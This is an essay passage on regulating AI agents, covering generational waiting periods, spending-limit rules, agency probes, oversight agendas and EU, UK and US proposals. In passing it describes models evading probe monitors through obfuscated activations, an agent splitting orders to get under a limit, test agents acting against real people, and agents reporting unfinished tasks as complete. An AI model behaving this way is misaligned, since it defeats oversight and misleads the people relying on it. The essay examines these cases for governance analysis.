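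Guston accepts that such work is not a complete solution, and Aykut and colleagues warn that studying the future can narrow the range of futures people consider possible. A more practical weakness is that the people consulted may have little power. Genus and Stirling criticise the wider movement for responsible innovation because public engagement often stays marginal while others make the main commitments elsewhere. Clerks who foresee a problem gain very little if they cannot delay the agent's deployment.

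### Understanding each generation before the next

The survey's requirement is easier to defend if it is weakened to say that developers should understand each generation of agents before using it to build the next. By that point the model exists, so researchers can probe it, and the developer can still retrain it or keep it away from important work. This is close to what Wiener asked for, and some proposed laws would impose a waiting period for a similar purpose. The step between generations needs particular care because an agent that writes training code or grades its successor's answers can pass on its faults.

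Even this demand would halt development if "understand" meant explaining everything, since the best published methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour. A workable version would focus on behaviour that could corrupt the next generation of models, such as sabotaging research or hiding mistakes. The developer would have to predict how often this behaviour occurs in new situations, find its causes, show that they can change it, and check whether the results depend on signs that the model is being tested.

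Pachocki raises a serious objection to requiring understanding first. There is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and Pachocki thinks one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. If so, understanding one generation of models could require building the next. Safety methods have often come from advances in capability. For example, reasoning models made it possible to monitor an agent by reading its reasoning. But Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less as models improve, so building more capable models does not guarantee that we will understand them better.

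Under the weaker demand, people may also train and test a model they do not yet understand. The UK AI Security Institute's agents acted against real people during a test, so developers would need strong containment from the start.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a generation of models takes four months to build and six to understand. Developers who never wait finish six generations in two years, while those who wait to understand each generation before building the next finish three. Waiting also delays every benefit of the later models, such as new medical treatments.

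If we ignore differences in timing, a delay is worthwhile when

$$\Delta p\cdot L>B,$$

where $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the probability of a disaster, $L$ is the loss it would cause and $B$ is the benefit forgone. If an agent would save a shop $20,000 a month, three months of study cost $60,000. If the study lowers the chance of a $500,000 fraud from 20% to 5%, it saves $75,000 on average and is worth doing.

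When $L$ is the loss of human control, almost any reduction in risk justifies a delay under the formula. But the formula does not justify waiting indefinitely if further study stops reducing the risk, or if waiting creates risks of its own. Pachocki considers the need for defences against other people's AI the strongest argument for continuing quickly, but in the same essay calls racing ahead at all costs absurd.

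How much a developer reduces the risk of catastrophe by waiting depends on what its competitors do. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they rush and a 2% chance if they wait, independently of each other. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 19% if both rush, about 12% if one waits and 4% if both wait. Waiting therefore helps a good deal even if the other developer rushes, contrary to a common excuse for not waiting. But if the rival responds by taking more risks, and its own chance of causing a catastrophe rises to 18%, the total is about 20% and the delay has not reduced the risk.

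Competition can also weaken the rules meant to restrain it. Ojanen and colleagues note that the European Commission proposed loosening its digital rules as geopolitical competition intensified. OpenAI says it will seek compatible international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development. Pachocki goes further and wants mandatory safety standards for continued development, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

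## Turning foresight into rules on agent behaviour

A mandatory standard has to state what an agent may not do, how to detect violations, and what happens when one is found. Suppose the shop, which already uses an agent for refunds, adds a second one to buy stock. This agent reads the sales figures, chooses suppliers and pays them. The owner worries that one mistake, or one fraudulent supplier, could empty the shop's account overnight.

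### Who sets the limit

When a shop uses an agent to make purchases, the agent's developer can limit its spending, for instance by training the model to ask before it makes an unusually large purchase. This limit applies wherever the model is used, but training only makes the behaviour likely, and the developer doesn't know each shop's budget. The shop, as the operator, can set a daily maximum in the payment tool's code. It knows its budget, but it can also raise the maximum on a busy day without telling anyone. A legislature can set a limit for everyone, including shops that would rather have none, but it has to write one rule for thousands of different businesses and may take years to correct a bad one.

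Legal limits usually work through the other two kinds, because a law cannot itself block a payment. A law can require the developer to test the model or the shop to cap the agent's spending. It can also make one of them pay for the damage and let them decide how to prevent it.

### The parts of a rule

A rule based on foresight needs four parts. For the purchasing agent, they could be:

1. **A predicted harm.** The agent spends far more than the shop can afford before anyone notices.
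2. **Something measurable.** The payment tool adds up everything the agent has spent since midnight.
3. **A threshold.** The total may not pass $2,000.
4. **A consequence.** The tool rejects further orders until a clerk approves them.

An instruction to "buy responsibly" is meant to prevent harm but doesn't specify anything to measure. Choosing a poor measure is almost as bad. If the shop limited each order to $500 instead of limiting the daily total, the agent could split an $1,800 order into four of $450. It could do this without intending to evade the limit, simply because it found that smaller orders go through.

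The threshold depends on a forecast. Suppose the agent goes wrong on one day in 1,000 and would then spend $50,000 by morning, and each check by a clerk costs $20. Suppose also that legitimate orders exceed $2,000 on one day in 20 and $500 on four days in five.

| Daily limit | Expected loss per day | Cost of checks per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50.00 | $0 | $50.00 |
| $2,000 | $2.00 | $1 | $3.00 |
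| $500 | $0.50 | $16 | $16.50 |

If the agent went wrong ten times as often as expected, the two limits would cost the same, $21 a day. The shop's forecast could therefore be wrong by almost a factor of ten and $2,000 would still be the better limit. A rule can be based on quite a rough forecast if the other parts are sound.

Proposals for governing AI often leave until later how to measure a model, where to set the thresholds, and who would do the assessing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework proposed by OpenAI for this. The framework is far more specific about overriding state laws than about any of these questions.

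### Regulating agency itself

Money is easy to count, but there is no such obvious measure for loss of control. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring and limiting agency itself, which they treat as separate from intelligence. They divide it into three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences whatever the task requires. A rigid purchasing agent might choose the cheapest supplier even when quality matters more.
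- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking. If a pet bed comes in two sizes, an independent agent picks one.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles. If one supplier has run out of beds, a persistent agent finds another.

Boddy and Joseph chose these because they appear most often in writing on agency, and offer them as a starting point rather than a complete list.

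For each dimension $d$, they would train two linear probes on the model's internal activity. A reader probe would score how rigid, independent or persistent the model is during a run. A control probe would supply a direction $v_{d,\ell}$ for steering the activity $h_\ell$ at chosen layers $\ell$:

$$h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\alpha_d\,v_{d,\ell}.$$

Someone sets a slider to a target between −1 and 1, and a controller adjusts $\alpha_d$ until the reader's score reaches that target. Setting $\alpha_d$ to 1 would shift the reader's output by one standard deviation on a standard set of cases, so that a setting would mean the same thing on different models. The idea comes from an earlier dashboard that let people see and change a chatbot's internal estimate of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

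With such scores, regulators would have four new tools. They could require developers to test high-risk agents under adversarial conditions before deployment, much as banks undergo stress tests. They could set different limits for different fields. They could require insurance, and insurers would charge more for highly agentic systems in sensitive fields. Finally, they could ban the development and deployment of any agent that scores above a set ceiling, similar to a limit on nuclear material.

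The proposal includes a measurement and several consequences, but no threshold. Regulators would need to know how much agency is dangerous in a given field to set one, and the paper has no data on this. It reports no experiments, and Boddy and Joseph say their approach still needs validation across fields and types of agent.

The closest evidence is about probes for other properties, and it is mixed. Steering corrected most of the web agent's invented actions but had little consistent effect on the grid agents' choices.

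Some of the suggested settings also look questionable. For critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph recommend low rigidity, low independence and high persistence, for the sake of reliability. But when the UK AI Security Institute's test agents acted against real people, the institute gave persistence towards a difficult goal as one of the causes. Independence also depends heavily on the scaffold, so limiting a model's score doesn't by itself limit the agent. For example, a model with a high score can't do much alone if the payment tool needs a clerk's approval for every order.

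### When developers aim at the score

Even a probe that worked well at first might not survive being written into law. Let $w$ be the direction along which the reader probe measures. If the reader and the adjustment use the same layer, the adjusted score is

$$w^\top(h+\alpha v)=w^\top h+\alpha\,w^\top v .$$

If $w^\top v$ is not zero, the controller can reach any target score by choosing $\alpha$, regardless of what the agent then does. Reaching the target score would therefore prove only that the controller works.

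Training could cause a bigger problem. Suppose a model represents its persistence $a$ along a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the probe's direction $w$, so that the probe's score is $a\cos\theta$. Training can lower the score by reducing $a$ or by increasing $\theta$. If $a$ stays the same, the score at 60 degrees is half what it would be at 0 degrees, and at 90 degrees it is zero, even though the agent is just as persistent. Customers pay for persistence, so a developer that trains for both a low score and good results may well increase the angle without meaning to cheat.

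Boddy and Joseph argue that internal measurements are more robust than output monitoring, because a deceptive agent could manipulate its outputs. This is plausible, but much less so if someone has optimised the model against the probe. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey and colleagues attacked probes that detect harmful activity. They could often cut the share of cases detected from 100% to zero, while the model still complied with 90% of the harmful requests. On a more complex task, writing database code, evading the probes made the model perform worse.

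A regulator could keep its probe secret, forbid developers to train against it, and fit a new one to each model. But fitting a new probe requires examples labelled by how the agent behaved, so the limits of behavioural tests would still apply. A probe score would probably be more useful as a warning that developers don't train against than as a threshold they have to meet.

### Setting an agent's bounds before it acts

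The people responsible for an agent can write down what it has to respect, instead of measuring its agency. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can oversee a busy agent just by watching it. Approving every action removes the benefit of delegating, and reviewing overall patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms. The paper gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students who need supervision, a pattern the leader would never have agreed to.

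Oversight should therefore begin before the agent acts, with a written "normative agenda" that has four kinds of content. For the purchasing agent, it might look like this:

- **Purposes:** keep popular goods in stock, and put reliability before price when the two conflict.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** buy only from approved suppliers, and spend at most $2,000 a day.
- **Considerations:** the shop has promised to support small local makers.
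- **Escalation triggers:** hand over to a clerk if a supplier changes its bank details, or if one supplier's share of the month's orders passes half.

The triggers bring a person back into the process under conditions set in advance, and they have all the parts of a rule. The promise to local makers has no threshold, and Baum and colleagues would not want to impose one, because they think no closed list of rules can settle every case in advance. Instead, the shop reads the records of many orders together, finds what it failed to write down, and revises the agenda.

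The account also assigns responsibility when something goes wrong. If the shop wrote a careless agenda or never read the records, it is at fault. If the system could not represent the agenda, or the agent did not follow it, the provider is responsible. If everyone did their job and harm still occurred, the person who set the agenda owes those affected an explanation, though not necessarily compensation. That person cannot use the excuse that nobody could have foreseen the particular action.

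This is a philosophical argument, and the evidence that Baum and colleagues cite suggests that current agents would struggle to put it into practice. Language models do well on clearly stated ethical puzzles but often miss morally relevant details when these are mixed with irrelevant ones. In a live test by outside researchers, agents reported unfinished tasks as complete, so a shop should check the payment records as well as the agent's own account.

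Written agendas and regular inspections can also satisfy an auditor without changing anything. Baum and colleagues concede that their framework makes this illusion of control easier to detect but does not prevent it. They recommend against deploying a high-risk agent until it meets their conditions.

### Europe and Singapore

Baum and colleagues say their framework is compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 9 also requires providers of these systems to identify known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The shop's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk.

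These duties have not taken effect yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for others.

The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which include the models inside most agents, began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code names four risks that they must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

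The code is unusually explicit in requiring developers to make forecasts, though it lets them choose the risk tiers that the forecasts refer to. Developers define these tiers mainly by what a model can do, and estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier they have reached so far. They need this forecast because they have to plan safeguards for a tier before any of their models reaches it.

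Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) describes it as apparently the only formal framework specifically for agentic AI. The Singapore framework defines agentic systems by their ability to plan over several steps towards an objective, but notes that there is no consensus on what an agent is. It is voluntary and recommends that organisations assess and limit risks before they deploy an agent, for example by restricting its tools and data. It also mentions that staff may lose basic skills when agents take over their work, an indirect effect that most other texts leave out, and recommends training to preserve those skills.

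### Britain's voluntary tests

Britain has no general requirement that developers test models before release. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily give the AI Security Institute early access to their models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that AI Minister Kanishka Narayan defended this arrangement in July but did not rule out legislation. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill.

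eWeek points out that any statutory test would have to cover either the bare model or the agent with its tools, credentials and network access. A law covering only the model would be simpler but would miss much of what makes an agent dangerous. If the law covered every agent, each shop that added a payment tool might need a new test. One compromise would be to test the model in a few demanding scaffolds and require another test only when an operator grants broader permissions than the model had in those tests.

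### Three proposals in Congress

State laws in California and New York already require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and system cards, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

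Three federal proposals, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
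| Main requirement | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, tested before internal or external deployment |
| Direct limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

The draft SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal deployment. Toh (2026) similarly argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

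Its most novel provision would let the regulator require developers to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. Both capability and inputs are hard to use as thresholds. A limit on measured capability gives developers a reason to make a strong model score low. Computation and other inputs are easier to measure, but better training methods can raise capability without increasing them.

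Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every 129 days, as METR estimated in October, it will grow about 19-fold in those 18 months. A threshold chosen for today's agents could therefore be out of date by the time it takes effect.

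### A waiting period between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

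The speed limit is the most concrete part. As VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, summarise it, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Suppose the next generation would take $T$ days of research with the old model, and the new model makes research $k$ times as fast. If research continues with the old model during a wait of $w$ days, and $w$ is less than $T$, the next generation takes

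$$w+\frac{T-w}{k}$$

days. With $T=120$ and $k=2$, that is 60 days with no wait and 105 with a wait of 90. With $k=20$, it is 6 days with no wait and about 92 with the wait. The delay is therefore modest while models help moderately, but it stops the process from running away if they begin to help enormously. With a 90-day wait, even an infinitely fast researcher could complete only about four generations a year.

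Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days, which by the same reasoning would allow 26 generations a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap to competition and investor pressure. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards.

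Days are easy to count, but the rule would still need to define "new model" and "using" it for development. If a company updates its model every week, there is no obvious date to start counting from.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Suppose each audit costs $1 million. A company that earns $10 billion from one family of models would spend 0.01% of that revenue on audits, while a firm with 50 custom models that earn $100,000 each would spend ten times its revenue.

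This is a strong objection to auditing every model but a weak one to auditing only frontier models, which are the subject of Amodei's principles. Exempting small models carries a risk, however, because people can download some of them and remove the safeguards through customisation. VandeHei and Allen say safety advocates have long raised this concern.

Some people who want stricter rules are also suspicious of Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked draft that the company had circulated in October, saying it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release.

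*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, and notes that the EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under liability, the government does not have to predict anything. A company that could have to pay for harm has a reason to forecast it, and knows its product better than a regulator does. But liability works only for harm that a court can trace to a product and that the company can afford to pay for, so it is a poor fit for catastrophes.

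Congress has not enacted any of these ideas. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects their prospects to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, although the White House may resist.

### What developers disclose

Regulators, insurers and shops can apply such rules only if they have information about agents, and developers publish little of it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. Developers had disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of them, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers also shared little about effects on society. A developer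 that disclosed no tests may still have run some, but a shop choosing a purchasing agent would have no way to tell.

### Few rules for indirect effects

Most of these laws and proposals concern what a model or agent might do itself, such as helping with a weapon, attacking a network or escaping control. Europe's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include foreseeable harm to "society as a whole", but the code's four compulsory risks are mostly direct ones. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals are divided in the same way. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research as subjects for mandatory tests. A separate framework covers economic disruption with wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net. These measures would mainly help people adapt and would not limit what agents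 do.

One reason is that an indirect effect rarely provides all four parts of a rule. Suppose 1,000 shops' agents read the same rumour of a shortage and each spends $1,900 on water bottles. Every agent stays within its $2,000 limit, but together they spend $1.9 million and cause the shortage they were trying to avoid. The shops can't measure the total, and no single agent has done anything that deserves a penalty.

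Stock exchanges solved a similar problem without predicting what any individual trader would do. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes. The predicted harm is a cascade of selling, and the measurement covers the whole market. A market used by agents could pause in the same way when orders for one product suddenly multiply. The operator of a single trading platform could impose this pause. If the agents buy through many separate websites, a legislature would first have to decide who collects the order figures and who may order a pause across all of them.
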